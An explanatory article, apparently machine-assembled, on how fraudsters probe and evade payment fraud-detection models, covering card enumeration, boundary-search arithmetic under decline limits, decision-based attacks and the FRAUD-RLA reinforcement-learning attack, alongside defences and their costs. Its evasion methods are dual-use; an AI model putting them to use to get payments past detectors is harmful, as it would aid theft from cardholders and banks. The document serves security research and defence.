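# How fraudsters evade fraud-detection models by probing them, and why model validation often omits adversarial testing

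## How a fraud detector decides, and what an attacker wants from it

Banks, card issuers and payment companies use fraud detectors to decide whether a payment goes through. A detector usually combines a statistical model, trained on past payments known to be fraudulent or genuine, with fixed rules handwritten by staff. Fraudsters encounter these systems whenever they try to spend from a stolen card or hijacked account, and they can learn from the responses. A probe is a payment attempt made partly to learn how the detector responds. Evasion is shaping a fraudulent payment so that a model already in use classifies it as genuine. Developers mostly test detectors on records of past payments, which don't show how fraudsters would react to the model being tested. Adversarial testing, which measures a model against an attacker who adapts to it, is much less common. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues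 (2025) found in *FRAUD-RLA* that the research literature lacks proper assessments of the risk from adaptive fraudsters.

Estimates of fraud losses vary with what they include. *FAA Framework* (2025), a paper on automating fraud investigations, puts worldwide credit card fraud losses above 12.5 billion US dollars in 2024. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) cites 32.39 billion for payment fraud in 2020, up from 9.84 billion in 2011. Neither paper's total shows how much of the loss was caused by fraudsters who study the detector.

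### From payment to decision

Suppose someone sends 600 euros at eleven at night to a payee the account holder has never paid. The detector starts from the payment's raw fields, such as the amount, time, payee and country. It then uses the account or card number to look up earlier payments and computes aggregated features from them, such as the amount spent in the last seven days. This history matters because 600 euros at night may be ordinary for one customer and very odd for another. For card payments, some detectors also compute aggregated features from the history of the shop's terminal.

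The model turns all of these inputs into a score, its estimate of the fraud risk, and the detector blocks payments that score at or above a threshold. Detectors also use rules. In the design that *ARMS* (2020) describes, each rule pairs a condition with an action (accept, alert or decline), and the condition can refer to the score, the payment's features or both. Several rules may apply to one payment and contradict each other, so staff rank them by priority. They can also switch any rule on or off at any time. *FRAUD-RLA*, by Lunghi and colleagues, assumes a simpler design in which a payment passes only if the rules and the model both accept it. An attacker facing the simpler design needs a low score, but that may not be enough. Under the ranked design, a high-priority accept rule could let through a payment to which the model gave a high score.

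People see only a small part of this traffic. *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020) describes a retail banking process in which an alert goes first to the customer, and then to a fraud specialist if the customer doesn't respond. In the card system of *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018), the detector raises a small, fixed number of alerts each day. The system averages two models, one trained on investigators' verdicts on these alerts and the other on labels that arrive later, to keep up with concept drift, the gradual change in how customers and fraudsters behave. Companies may also pull payments at random for review, which *FAA Framework* calls crucial for finding kinds of fraud that existing models miss.

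There is therefore a good chance that no investigator will look at a fraudulent payment with a low score. Researchers who attack image classifiers usually try to keep their changes too small for a person to notice. Lunghi and colleagues point out that fraudsters have little need to do this, because getting past the automatic checks is enough.

### A toy model

An invented model with three inputs is enough to show most of what follows. It computes a sum:

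sum = −4 + 0.004 × (amount in euros) + 1.5 (if the payee is new) + 0.8 (if it is night)

The score is 1 / (1 + e^(−sum)), the logistic regression formula, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives a score of 0.5, which is the threshold, so the model blocks whenever the sum is 0 or more.

The 600-euro night payment to a new payee has a sum of −4 + 2.4 + 1.5 + 0.8 = 0.7 and a score of 0.67, so the model blocks it. The same payment at midday doesn't get the 0.8 for night, so its sum is −0.1, its score is 0.475, and it passes.

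The decision boundary separates the payments the detector approves from those it blocks. In this example, it lies where the sum equals zero. For a new payee, that is 425 euros by night and 625 euros by day. For a payee the customer has paid before, it is 800 euros by night and 1,000 euros by day. A fixed rule could move the boundary. If the bank also declined every payment above 500 euros to a new payee, it would then decline the midday payment, even though its score had not changed. Real detectors have many more inputs, and their boundaries are rarely this regular.

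A fraudster has more control over some of the three inputs than others. The fraudster can freely choose the amount and the hour. Whether the payee is new is a very simple aggregated feature because it depends on the account's history, and a thief who has only the card or the login may not know its value. Lunghi and colleagues describe the attacker in these terms, dividing a payment's features into those the attacker controls, those the attacker knows but does not control (such as the card number), and those the attacker cannot see.

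### Measuring a detector when fraud is rare

Accuracy, the share of decisions that are right, is nearly useless for judging a fraud detector. If 100 of 10,000 payments are fraudulent, a detector that approves every payment is 99% accurate but stops no fraud.

Two other measures do better. Precision is the share of blocked payments that really were fraudulent, and recall is the share of frauds that the detector blocked. If a detector blocks 150 of the 10,000 payments and 80 of those are frauds, its precision is 80/150, or 53%, and its recall is 80/100, or 80%. It has missed 20 frauds and annoyed 70 honest customers. Moving the threshold trades one measure against the other, as in these invented counts for a single detector:

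| Threshold | Payments blocked | Frauds among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 45 | 90% | 45% |
| Middle | 150 | 80 | 53% | 80% |
| Low | 500 | 95 | 19% | 95% |
| Zero (block everything) | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 100% |

PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarizes the table in one number between 0 and 1. One common method multiplies each gain in recall by the precision at that threshold and adds the results, which gives 0.45 × 0.90 + 0.35 × 0.53 + 0.15 × 0.19 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 0.62. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that scores payments at random gets about 0.01, the fraction of payments in the data that are fraudulent.

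A better-known summary is the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the share of genuine payments blocked. On the same four rows the area is about 0.97, which sounds nearly perfect. Wrongly blocking 70 or even 405 of the 9,900 genuine payments barely raises the share blocked, but it sharply lowers precision. PR-AUC therefore suits data in which fraud is rare. All these measures ignore the size of payments, so missing a fraud of 5 euros counts as much as missing one of 5,000.

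### Four kinds of attack

The usual reference for attacks on statistical models is AI 100-2, a taxonomy for voluntary use from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the current final edition. It sorts attacks on classifiers, such as fraud detectors, by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. NIST (2026) released a draft successor in November, open for comment until 18 December, that concentrates on agentic systems, which are AI programs that act on their own towards a goal.

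In evasion, the attacker alters the input to a deployed model and leaves the model unchanged. Moving the 600-euro payment from night to midday is evasion. The change of hour is the perturbation, a change to an input's features made to change the model's decision. NIST classes evasion as an integrity violation because the model produces the result the attacker wants.

Poisoning corrupts the training data, or in some versions the model itself, so that the trained model has a flaw. It can serve the same purpose as evasion, or it can degrade the model for everyone, which NIST calls an availability breakdown. In their 2023 survey, Lunghi and colleagues consider poisoning a poor fit for payment fraud because outsiders cannot normally reach the training set, and even many fraudsters working together would struggle to add enough payments to shift a model trained on all of a bank's traffic. The second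 reason seems weaker where a company retrains part of its detector on a few investigated alerts, although the attacker would also have to fool the investigator who labels them. Vassilev and colleagues do record real poisoning attempts against systems that update continuously, including mass mailings meant to corrupt Gmail's spam filter.

Model extraction means using a model's answers to build a working copy of it, and model inversion means using them to infer sensitive facts about people or training data. NIST classes both as privacy attacks. It treats model inversion as a form of data reconstruction and limits the term to recovering typical examples of a class the model was trained to recognise. Even a yes or no can leak something personal. At night, the toy model blocks a 500-euro payment to a new payee (the sum is 0.3) and approves one to a familiar payee (−1.2). Anyone who sees the approval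 and knows the formula can conclude that the customer has paid this payee before.

Evasion changes the fraudulent payment, and poisoning changes the data the model learns from. Extraction and inversion gather information without changing the model, but extraction is often preparation for another attack, because an attacker with a good copy of the model can work out an evasion on it in private. In live payments, gathering information and committing fraud can overlap. A researcher attacking an image classifier can send it any number of trial pictures before choosing one to use, whereas a fraudster's trial is itself a payment, which brings in money if it passes and may lose the fraudster the card if it fails.

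### How much the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model completely, including its structure and training data. For the toy model, this means having the formula, so the attacker can calculate the best evasion. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. The output is sometimes a score, but a fraudster normally sees only an approval or a decline, which makes the attack harder. Vassilev and colleagues note that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Sending that many is easy when the target is a cloud service, but it is a lot when each query is a payment attempt.

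Grey-box attacks fall between white-box and black-box. An attacker might know that the toy model uses the amount, the hour and the payee, but not know its weights. *FRAUD-RLA* assumes roughly this kind of attacker, who knows how the detector builds its features and perhaps some fixed facts about the card, but has neither the weights nor the aggregated values. The paper calls its attack black-box because the attack does not require knowing the classifier. Since these labels are used loosely, it is safer to ask exactly what a given attacker has. An attacker with suitable data can also train a surrogate model, design an evasion against it with white-box methods, and hope that the evasion also works on the real detector, which is called transfer.

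Researchers disagree about how much knowledge a tester should assume the attacker has. An old security principle holds that secrets leak, so a system should withstand an attacker who knows everything about it, and Vassilev and colleagues give this worst case as the main reason to study white-box attacks. Lunghi and colleagues argue that stealing the weights of a bank's model, which change with each update, is unlikely to work at the scale needed to threaten the system. Both views can be right, because a white-box test puts a limit on the possible damage, while a grey-box test is more useful for estimating near-term losses.

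### Recorded data and an attacker who reacts

Suppose there are 100 recorded frauds, all 600-euro payments to new payees, 80 made at night and 20 by day. The toy model blocks the 80 and misses the 20, a recall of 80%. Once it is live, the night-time fraudsters find that their payments fail and switch to the daytime. All 100 payments now have a sum of −0.1, and recall falls to zero. The change costs the fraudsters nothing. If they could only make payments at night, they would have to go below 425 euros and give up at least 29% of each payment, so the model would reduce losses even while missing every fraud. Recall on the recorded payments is 80% in both cases, so it doesn't show which one applies.

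Out-of-time testing, in which developers test a model on data from a later period than its training data, detects concept drift, including changes in fraudsters' behavior. But fraudsters made those changes in response to the detector running at the time, so the data contains no attempts to evade the new model.

Attackers can fool real detectors with simple changes. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, websites that imitate real ones to steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to fool it, using simple changes such as cropping or blurring an image. Researchers have often tested their own defences against fairly weak attackers, and stronger attacks have then broken them. In one paper that NIST cites, attacks designed for each defence defeated 13 of them, although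 the inventors had already tried to test against attackers who adapt. Even a test of that kind can therefore be too weak to reveal a defence's flaws.

Much of that evidence comes from images, where an attacker can slightly change every pixel. A payment has to obey the rules that real records obey. For example, the amount cannot be negative, and the total spent in the last week has to match the payments actually made. Results on images may therefore overstate the danger to a bank. Lunghi and colleagues also warn that making a model more robust tends to reduce its accuracy, which is hard to justify where the threat is absent. Testing against an attacker who reacts also requires decisions that testing on records does not, such as which features the attacker can change, what response the attacker sees after each attempt, and how many cards the attacker can lose.

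## Card testing: probing in live payment systems

Fraudsters already send huge numbers of payment attempts to see which ones succeed. Visa's *Biannual Threats Report* (2025) defines this practice, which it calls enumeration, as automated testing of card details through online purchases to guess the full card number, expiry date or security code. A script submits one combination after another at a shop's checkout, and an approval means the details are right. Card testing is a wider term that also covers checking which cards in a stolen batch still work.

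Visa's network carries payments between shops' banks and card issuers, so Visa can count attempts that no single shop would notice. In the second half of 2024, it saw hundreds of millions of suspected enumeration transactions, 22% more than in the previous half-year. The number of card numbers under attack rose by only 8%, so each received about 13% more attempts on average. Visa estimated that enumeration led to around 1.1 billion US dollars of fraud in one year.

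Attacks have grown since then, but losses have fallen. Visa's *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026) covers July to December 2025, when enumeration losses were 16% lower than a year earlier and the company blocked 13% more unique attacks. The autumn edition, which Visa (2026) announced in November, has the newest figures, for January to June 2026. Enumeration volume was 35% higher than a year before, the company blocked three times as many enumeration transactions as in the previous half-year, and related losses fell by 21.4%. If volume and losses cover the same attacks, the loss per attempt dropped by about 42%.

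That is probably good news, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because stolen details can sit unused for a long time. Visa's *Five Forces Reshaping Payment Security in 2025* (2025) analysed card data recovered from two criminal markets and linked 85 to 93% of the exposed accounts to enumeration at least twelve months earlier. If such delays are common, much of the loss from the extra testing in early 2026 has yet to occur. Criminals may also have changed methods, and Visa believes they are turning from stolen card details to tricking people into paying. Visa also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells fraud protection to banks. Its *Newsroom* announced on 1 December 2026 that it had completed its purchase of BioCatch, a fraud-detection firm.

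### What fraudsters are known to learn

A bank may decline a test payment because the card number doesn't exist, the expiry date is wrong, the owner has cancelled the card or its fraud score is too high. Card testers mostly want to know about the first three, which determine whether the card is usable. To map a detector's decision boundary, a fraudster would need working cards and would vary the amount, time of day or shop to see which payments fail. There is much less public evidence of this than of card testing.

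The closest example concerns timing. A fraudster who has tricked a customer out of a one-time passcode can load the customer's card into a phone wallet, which pays with a substitute for the card number called a token. Visa found that in 2024 the rate of this fraud in the first seven days after a token's activation fell by 29% worldwide, and concluded that fraudsters were waiting a week or more before spending. It advised banks to apply the rules they use for brand-new tokens to any token making its first payment, however old. Waiting until a rule on token age no longer applies is the same sort of evasion as moving the toy model's payment from night to midday. However, part of the fall may be a real reduction in fraud, and fraudsters who learned to wait could have learned it from one another without deliberate probing.

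Testers also seem to shape their attempts to fit velocity limits, which cap the number of attempts per card, device or shop in a given time. Visa describes enumeration spread over shops around the world so that the number of attempts at each stays below the limit. Visa can observe the spreading but has to infer the motive. The tactic takes very little knowledge, since anyone can guess that a shop will notice thousands of attempts in an hour.

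According to Visa, criminals use AI and agentic systems to test payment controls, write phishing messages and refine malicious code. "Payment controls" could mean anything from the security-code check to the statistical model. The Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman, in *AI automates attacks against third-party payment providers* (2026), reported that AI agents allow criminals to test fraud controls continuously. But according to a French summary that gars d1 (2026) reposted on a stock-market forum, Visa estimated only that such agents could do this. Continuous testing is therefore better read as a forecast than as a documented practice.

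Boundary mapping may be more common than the public record shows. Banks have good reason not to publish how criminals got past them, and a patient search would look like ordinary fraud in the data, with a few declines followed by some approvals and no payment labeled as a probe. These reasons explain why evidence could be missing, but they are not evidence that boundary mapping is common.

### Structuring: a limit that anyone can look up

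Cash reporting is a much better documented case of people adjusting their behaviour to stay under a limit. US law requires banks to report cash transactions of more than 10,000 dollars. The figure is public, so nobody needs to probe for it. Some customers avoid the report by splitting a large sum into smaller ones, which is called structuring. Congress made structuring a crime in 1986, even when the money is legal.

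Dennis Hastert, a former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, pleaded guilty to structuring in 2015. According to prosecutors, he first made fifteen withdrawals of 50,000 dollars. When bank staff asked about them, he understood what had prompted the questions and switched to withdrawals of under 10,000 dollars. He made at least 106 of these, totaling 952,000 dollars and averaging just under 9,000.

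Banks respond by calculating a simple aggregated feature, the total of a person's cash transactions over the day, and by looking for repeated amounts just under the limit. These checks also flag honest people. A shopkeeper may deposit 9,000 dollars at a time because the shop's insurance doesn't cover more cash than that. In 2017 the US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed structuring cases in which the tax authority had seized money, and found that most of the money came from legal sources.

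Structuring shows that people will go to the trouble of making many small transactions to stay under a fixed limit. It is weaker evidence about fraud detectors, because their boundaries are secret and depend on many features at once.

### What a limit on declines is worth

If a fraudster with a working card tries to find the boundary between approved and declined transactions, the bank could freeze the card after one or two declines. In a simple case, one can calculate exactly how much this helps.

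The attacker varies only the payment amount, between 0 and 1,000 euros. The detector approves every payment below a fixed boundary somewhere in that range and declines the rest. The attacker can make at most n probes and has to stop after d declines.

Each probe has two possible results, so the whole search produces a string of approvals and declines. If two positions of the boundary would produce the same string, the attacker can't tell them apart. The number of strings of length n with exactly i declines is C(n,i), the number of ways to choose i things out of n. (A search that stops early can be filled up with approvals to length n.) The attacker can therefore distinguish at most this many positions:

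C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d)

A well-planned search reaches that maximum number of positions, f(n,d). If the first probe is declined, the boundary is at or below that amount, and the attacker has n − 1 probes and d − 1 declines left to find it. If it passes, the boundary is higher, and n − 1 probes and all d declines remain. So f(n,d) = f(n−1,d−1) + f(n−1,d), and the sum above satisfies this equation. This is the same problem as the egg-dropping puzzle, which asks how to find the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall with only a few eggs to break.

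With seven probes, one permitted decline gives 1 + 7 = 8 positions, two give 1 + 7 + 21 = 29, and no limit gives 2^7 = 128. Dividing 1,000 euros by these numbers gives the width of the range in which the boundary could still lie:

| Probes | One decline allowed | Two declines allowed | No limit on declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 positions, 250 euros | 7 positions, 143 euros | 8 positions, 125 euros |
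| 7 | 8 positions, 125 euros | 29 positions, 34 euros | 128 positions, 8 euros |
| 20 | 21 positions, 48 euros | 211 positions, 5 euros | 1,048,576 positions, under a cent |

The toy model's boundary for a night payment to a new payee is 425 euros. An attacker limited to one decline has to raise the amount in steps. Payments of 125, 250 and 375 euros pass and 500 fails, which places the boundary between 375 and 500. An attacker with no limit on declines can halve the range with each probe and, after seven probes, place the boundary between about 422 and 430 euros.

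Limiting declines helps the bank only modestly. The attacker who had to stop after one decline knows that 375 euros is safe, which is only 50 euros below the true boundary, and stole 750 euros while finding this out. Averaged over all positions of the boundary, an attacker who spends the largest amount known to pass falls short of the boundary by half the width of the remaining range. That is about 62 euros with one decline allowed, 17 with two and 4 with no limit. The average boundary is 500 euros, so the strictest limit reduces each payment by roughly an eighth.

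Most of the simplifying assumptions make the search easier than it would be in practice. Even the toy model has four boundaries, one for each combination of day or night with a new or familiar payee, and a real detector has many features. Ten yes-or-no features would allow 1,024 combinations, each possibly with its own boundary. Finding every boundary would take a great many cards if each card could be declined only once. But a fraudster learning from approvals and declines needs to find only one profitable kind of payment that passes.

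A real boundary also moves, because banks retrain their models and each approved probe adds to the amount spent in the last seven days, which may raise the score of the next payment. Declines can mislead the attacker too, since a payment can fail for reasons unrelated to the model. If 5% of payments below the boundary fail for such reasons, an attacker raising the amount step by step towards 425 euros has a 14% chance of a false decline in the first three steps, which would make the estimate too low. A bank could add such errors on purpose, but at the same rate it would have to decline one legitimate payment in twenty.

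The calculation favours the bank by giving the attacker a single allowance of declines, whereas banks often count declines per card. If a batch of cards shares the same boundary, two cards that allow one decline each are as useful to the attacker as one card that allows two. With seven such cards, the attacker can make all seven probes without being constrained by the limit.

### Defences, and what they cost honest customers

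Velocity limits restrict the other number in the formula, the total number of probes. Three probes can't distinguish more than eight positions, however many declines the attacker can tolerate. The effect on card testing is more direct, because a tester who needs thousands of guesses can't make them at a shop that accepts five an hour from one device. The limits also affect legitimate customers who look like testers, such as employees of an office that shares one internet address, a family buying concert tickets with one card on several phones, and anyone who keeps mistyping an expiry date.

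Fraudsters can avoid a shop's limit on attempts by spreading their tests across many shops. If they divide 6,000 tests among 2,000 shops, each shop receives three, and a limit of ten never triggers, although the total would alarm anyone who could see it. Visa says it now looks for such attacks across its whole network, because rules at a single shop or bank miss them. Blocking at that scale can stop many legitimate payments. Visa reviews the likely effect on these payments before it blocks an attack, and its targeted blocks against various threats declined more than 134 million transactions in the second half of 2024. The company presumes these were fraudulent, so the total also includes any genuine payments blocked by mistake.

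Banks and shops can also make each decline less informative. Suppose that a card has 60 possible expiry dates and 1,000 possible security codes. If the shop's reply reveals which of the two is wrong, a tester can find them separately in at most 1,060 attempts. If every failure gets the same reply, the tester may have to try all 60,000 combinations. However, an honest customer who mistyped one digit gets the same unhelpful message and may abandon the purchase or phone the bank. The method is also limited because the customer eventually has to learn whether the payment went through. A shop that posts its goods can delay telling the customer by accepting the order and cancelling it later, but a shop that sells downloads can't.

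Linking related attempts addresses the weakness of counting declines per card. If a shared device, delivery address or timing pattern reveals that one person is using seven cards, the bank can apply a single decline limit to all seven. Fraudsters respond by varying whatever the bank uses to link the cards. Looser matching catches more of them, but it also links strangers, such as residents of the same student hostel, so one person's declines can freeze another person's card.

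A fourth defence tries to detect the probing itself. Researchers have developed it mainly for image classifiers, where an attacker who sees only the classifier's decisions may need up to tens of thousands of very similar pictures to find the boundary. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes how attackers have responded. An early version compared the queries within one account, which an attacker could avoid by opening several accounts. A later one, Blacklight, compares every query with fingerprints of past queries from all users. Lee and colleagues evaded it with pictures that were alike in substance but had different fingerprints. Another attack adds random changes to its queries, so the defender has to treat looser resemblances as suspicious. This causes more false alarms, for example on stills from a surveillance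 camera, which can look as alike as an attacker's queries.

The researchers propose keeping part of the comparison random and secret and adding a second check based on the scores, which the defender can see even when the attacker can't. An attacker chooses each query based on the last answer, so the scores in an attack depend on one another over time. They expect no such dependence among the scores of harmless camera stills. On sequences that mixed honest and hostile queries, the method detected every attack with a false-alarm rate of 6%, while the best earlier methods detected 97% with a false-alarm rate of 42%.

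Payments would be a harder setting. Honest customers often make near-identical payments, such as monthly rent, and someone whose 600-euro purchase is refused may well try 300. The base rate is also a problem. If a bank applied a test with those error rates to a million cards, of which 1,000 belonged to probers, it would catch all 1,000 but wrongly flag about 60,000 others, so fewer than 2% of the flagged cards would belong to probers.

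One clue that does carry over is that precise searches cluster around the boundary. In the halving search on the toy model, four of the seven probes fall within 20 euros of 425, and their scores are all close to 0.5. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier method that flags accounts with many such queries. Banks look for structuring similarly, by searching for deposits just under 10,000 dollars. An attacker who climbs in steps of 125 euros never gets that close to the boundary, and so is harder to spot but has a worse estimate of where it lies.

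The harm a false alarm does depends on how the bank responds. Freezing 60,000 cards to stop 1,000 probers would be absurd, but asking 60,000 customers to confirm one payment in the bank's app might be acceptable. Visa uses this kind of extra authentication for suspicious attempts to add a card to a phone wallet. A fraudster who has only the card details can't pass the check, but one who has taken over the customer's phone or bank login often can.

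## FRAUD-RLA: learning what passes from approvals and declines

A fraudster who has no data for training a surrogate model can still learn from each of the detector's approvals and declines. The halving search for a safe amount does this with a single number. Researchers who study image classifiers have developed methods that do it with thousands of numbers at once, called decision-based attacks because the attacker sees only the model's final decision, not its score. Lunghi and colleagues designed FRAUD-RLA because they thought these methods unsuited to card fraud.

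### Moving along the boundary

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, the first such method to work on large image classifiers. The attack starts from an image that the model already gets wrong, such as random noise, and gradually makes it more like the original image while keeping it misclassified. Earlier attacks mostly changed the original little by little until the model got it wrong.

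In each round the attacker adds a small random change that keeps the image at the same distance from the original, and checks that the model is still wrong. If it is, the attacker takes a small step towards the original and checks again. The attacker discards any change that makes the model answer correctly. The image therefore moves along the decision boundary while getting closer to the original. The attack also sets its own step sizes. Up close, the boundary is nearly flat, so about half of the random sideways changes should leave the model wrong. If far fewer do, the steps are too long. The search ends when even tiny steps towards the original fail.

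In the toy model, the "original" would be the payment the fraudster wants to make, 600 euros at night to a new payee. The fraudster would start from any payment that passes, such as 100 euros at night, and keep only approved changes that bring it closer to the target. The fraudster would reach 425 euros at night, or might try a different hour and end at 600 euros by day.

The method took about 1.2 million model calls per image to finish on ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. A white-box attack found changes of similar size with about 16,000 predictions and as many gradient calculations. Brendel and colleagues point out that their attack needs far fewer calls if the change only has to be too small for people to see.

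Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, cut the number of calls by using the failures that the Boundary Attack discards. A failed change is informative, since it shows which direction leads back across the boundary. Their attack first runs a halving search to reach a point on the boundary. It then tries B small random changes around that point, starting with B = 100, and records +1 for each change that keeps the model's mistake and −1 for each that doesn't. With u₁ to u_B as the changes and φ₁ to φ_B as the results, it computes

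direction = (φ₁u₁ + φ₂u₂ + … + φ_B u_B) / B

which points, approximately, straight away from the boundary into the region where the model is wrong. At the toy model's limit of 425 euros, adding 10 euros leads to a decline (−1) and subtracting 10 to an approval (+1). The average is −10, so the direction is towards smaller amounts. The attack jumps that way, halving the jump until the model is wrong again, and then goes back to the boundary with another halving search.

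HopSkipJump improved most on the Boundary Attack when queries were few. On a classifier of small photographs, the median distance from the original image after 1,000 queries was 0.56 for HopSkipJump and 2.78 for the Boundary Attack. The distances were 0.21 and 2.34 after 5,000 queries, and 0.13 and 0.27 after 20,000.

### Records instead of pictures

Payment records include categories such as country and card type, and random changes to a category can't be meaningfully averaged. *Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) adapts the search to such data. Its attack ranks the features with SHAP, which estimates how much each feature contributed to a model's decision, and concentrates on the influential ones. It shifts numbers by random amounts within their valid range and switches categories to other valid values. It widens the changes until the decision flips, then halves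 the gap between the last record that didn't flip the decision and the first that did. Finally, it moves features back towards their original values as long as the decision stays flipped.

The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against each of eight models on each of five public datasets. On credit card applications, the rate was 95.8% against XGBoost (a standard model built from many decision trees), 95.9% against a random forest and 97.4% against logistic regression.

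The number of queries the attack needs is harder to determine. Kazoom and colleagues count iterations, with a limit of ten, and on the card applications the attack used all ten against every model but one. An iteration can take several queries, because each halving step and each attempt to restore a feature requires an answer from the model. By their formula, restoring features takes up to K × d queries, where d is the number of features and K the number of tries for each, so 20 features and three tries would take up to 60. The SHAP ranking also requires queries. An attack limited to ten iterations could therefore use many times ten queries per record.

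Some of the success rates also overstate how well the attack works. One of the eight models, a language model without any fine-tuning, was right on only 53% of the card applications before the attack, so changing its answer every time shows little about the attack's strength. None of the five datasets contains payment fraud. Someone applying for a card knows most of what is on the form, having filled it in, whereas a thief with a stolen card knows little about the account's history.

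### When a decline costs more than an approval

All these attacks try to minimize the total number of queries. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) argue that attacks on security systems should instead minimize the queries that the model flags, because a flagged query can get an account suspended while an accepted one has almost no consequence. They counted both kinds for several attacks on ResNet-50. To get equally close to the original images, the Boundary Attack typically needed 4,555 queries, of which the model flagged 3,843, and HopSkipJump needed 1,752, with 953 flagged. If each query were a payment and the bank froze a card after two declines, HopSkipJump would use up 477 cards to alter one input. A payment has far fewer numbers to adjust than a photograph, so the real figure would be lower, but the share of declines would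 probably stay near half because queries close to a boundary fall on either side about equally often.

Debenedetti and colleagues used a strategy from the egg-dropping puzzle to reduce flagged queries, approaching the boundary in small steps so that each search along a line draws only one flag. This doesn't work for the random changes around a boundary point, because the attacker can't tell in advance which side of the boundary they will land on. The redesigned attacks drew 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flags. The stealthiest, a version of HopSkipJump, needed 350 to 1,400 times as many accepted queries.

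That would be a terrible trade for someone uploading pictures, but in payment fraud an accepted query is a successful theft. The researchers' cost formula assigns a small cost to every query and a large cost to each flagged one, but for a card thief an accepted query has a negative cost. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) generalises the approach to any ratio between the two costs, but still leaves out queries that earn money. The defender also has an advantage, because *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a security team.

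### Why card fraud needs a different attack

Lunghi and colleagues make a broader objection in their FRAUD-RLA paper. A fraudster's trials are real payments, so there is no separate practice phase for making hundreds of queries. Boundary-following methods also search around one particular input, so they have to start again for each new payment and the effort per fraud never falls.

To follow the boundary, the fraudster also needs to know where the current input lies, and can't tell without the aggregated features. Malware on the customer's device could reveal past payments, but Lunghi and colleagues consider infecting a device much harder than stealing or cloning a card, and so unlikely on a large scale.

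Finally, image attacks spend most of their queries making the change small. The objection that this effort is wasted in card fraud is a little too strong, because a thief who wanted 600 euros cares whether the approved payment is for 425 euros or 5.

According to their 2023 survey, an approval doesn't prove that a card is safe to use again, because an investigator may block it hours later. An attacker with unlimited cards could avoid this problem by using each card once, but the survey leaves open how many cards a realistic attacker would need.

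### A gamble repeated thousands of times

FRAUD-RLA learns a general policy, a rule for choosing payments that are likely to pass, instead of searching around a single payment. The rule sets the features the attacker controls, such as the amount, based on features the attacker knows but can't change, such as the card's brand. The attacker never sees the remaining features, such as the spending history.

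Each payment is a decision problem with a single step. One round goes like this:

1. The simulation supplies a card and a setting. The attacker sees the known features and nothing else.
2. A small neural network turns the known features into a bell curve over the controllable ones, and the attack draws values from the curve at random.
3. The detector judges the complete payment, including the features the attacker can't see. The reward is 1 for an approval and 0 for a decline.
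4. The attack adjusts the network and moves on to a new payment.

FRAUD-RLA adjusts its policy using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method. A second network estimates the expected reward from the known features. PPO makes similar choices more likely when a payment earns more than this estimate, and less likely when it earns less. It also limits the size of each adjustment, so a single lucky approval can't change the policy much.

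Suppose the policy for night payments to new payees in the toy model starts with an average of 500 euros and a standard deviation of 150. Payments below the boundary of 425 euros pass, so about 31% get through. Approvals shift the policy towards smaller amounts. With an average of 300 and a standard deviation of 75, about 95% pass. The network also learns how the features vary together, so it could pair large amounts with daytime and small ones with night.

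The random draws matter because the attacker has to learn which payments pass while also getting as many through as possible. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. Suppose there are ten kinds of payment, nine of which pass 20% of the time and one 90% of the time. A fraudster who picks at random gets 27% through. Trying each kind five times uses 50 attempts and yields about 13.5 approvals, the same as picking at random. But if those tries reveal the best kind, the next 50 attempts yield 45 approvals. The total is then about 59 approvals over 100 attempts, against 27 for random picking, and about 869 against 270 over 1,000 attempts. In this example, someone with only 50 attempts gains nothing from learning, so the number of available cards largely decides whether an attack like FRAUD-RLA is worth running.

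### Same test scores, very different robustness

Lunghi and colleagues tried the attack on simulated card payments, on real European card payments from 2013 and on artificial clusters of points. Each detector combined a model, either a neural network or a random forest, with a rule that rejected unusually extreme values. The comparison was an imitation attack, which fits a simple statistical distribution to genuine payments and draws the controllable features from it. They tried several distributions and reported the best, so the bar was fairly high. These are the shares of attempts that passed in a selection of the tests:

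| Data and attacker's position | Model | First 300 | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, all features controlled | Neural network | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Simulated, all features controlled | Random forest | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Simulated, customer and terminal features unknown | Neural network | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| Simulated, customer and terminal features unknown | Random forest | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
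| Real, a quarter of features fixed and half unknown | Neural network | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| Real, a quarter of features fixed and half unknown | Random forest | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.34 |

An attacker who controls everything does better by imitating genuine customers, but that much control is unrealistic. The rows with unknown features are closer to what a card thief faces.

When the attacker didn't know the customer and terminal features, the neural network failed to stop most of the fraudulent payments. The figures are running averages that include the less successful early attempts, so they understate how good the policy became. They imply about 60 declines in the first 300 attempts, 10 in the next 700 and 50 in the last 3,000. After the first 300, more than 98% of the fraudulent payments passed.

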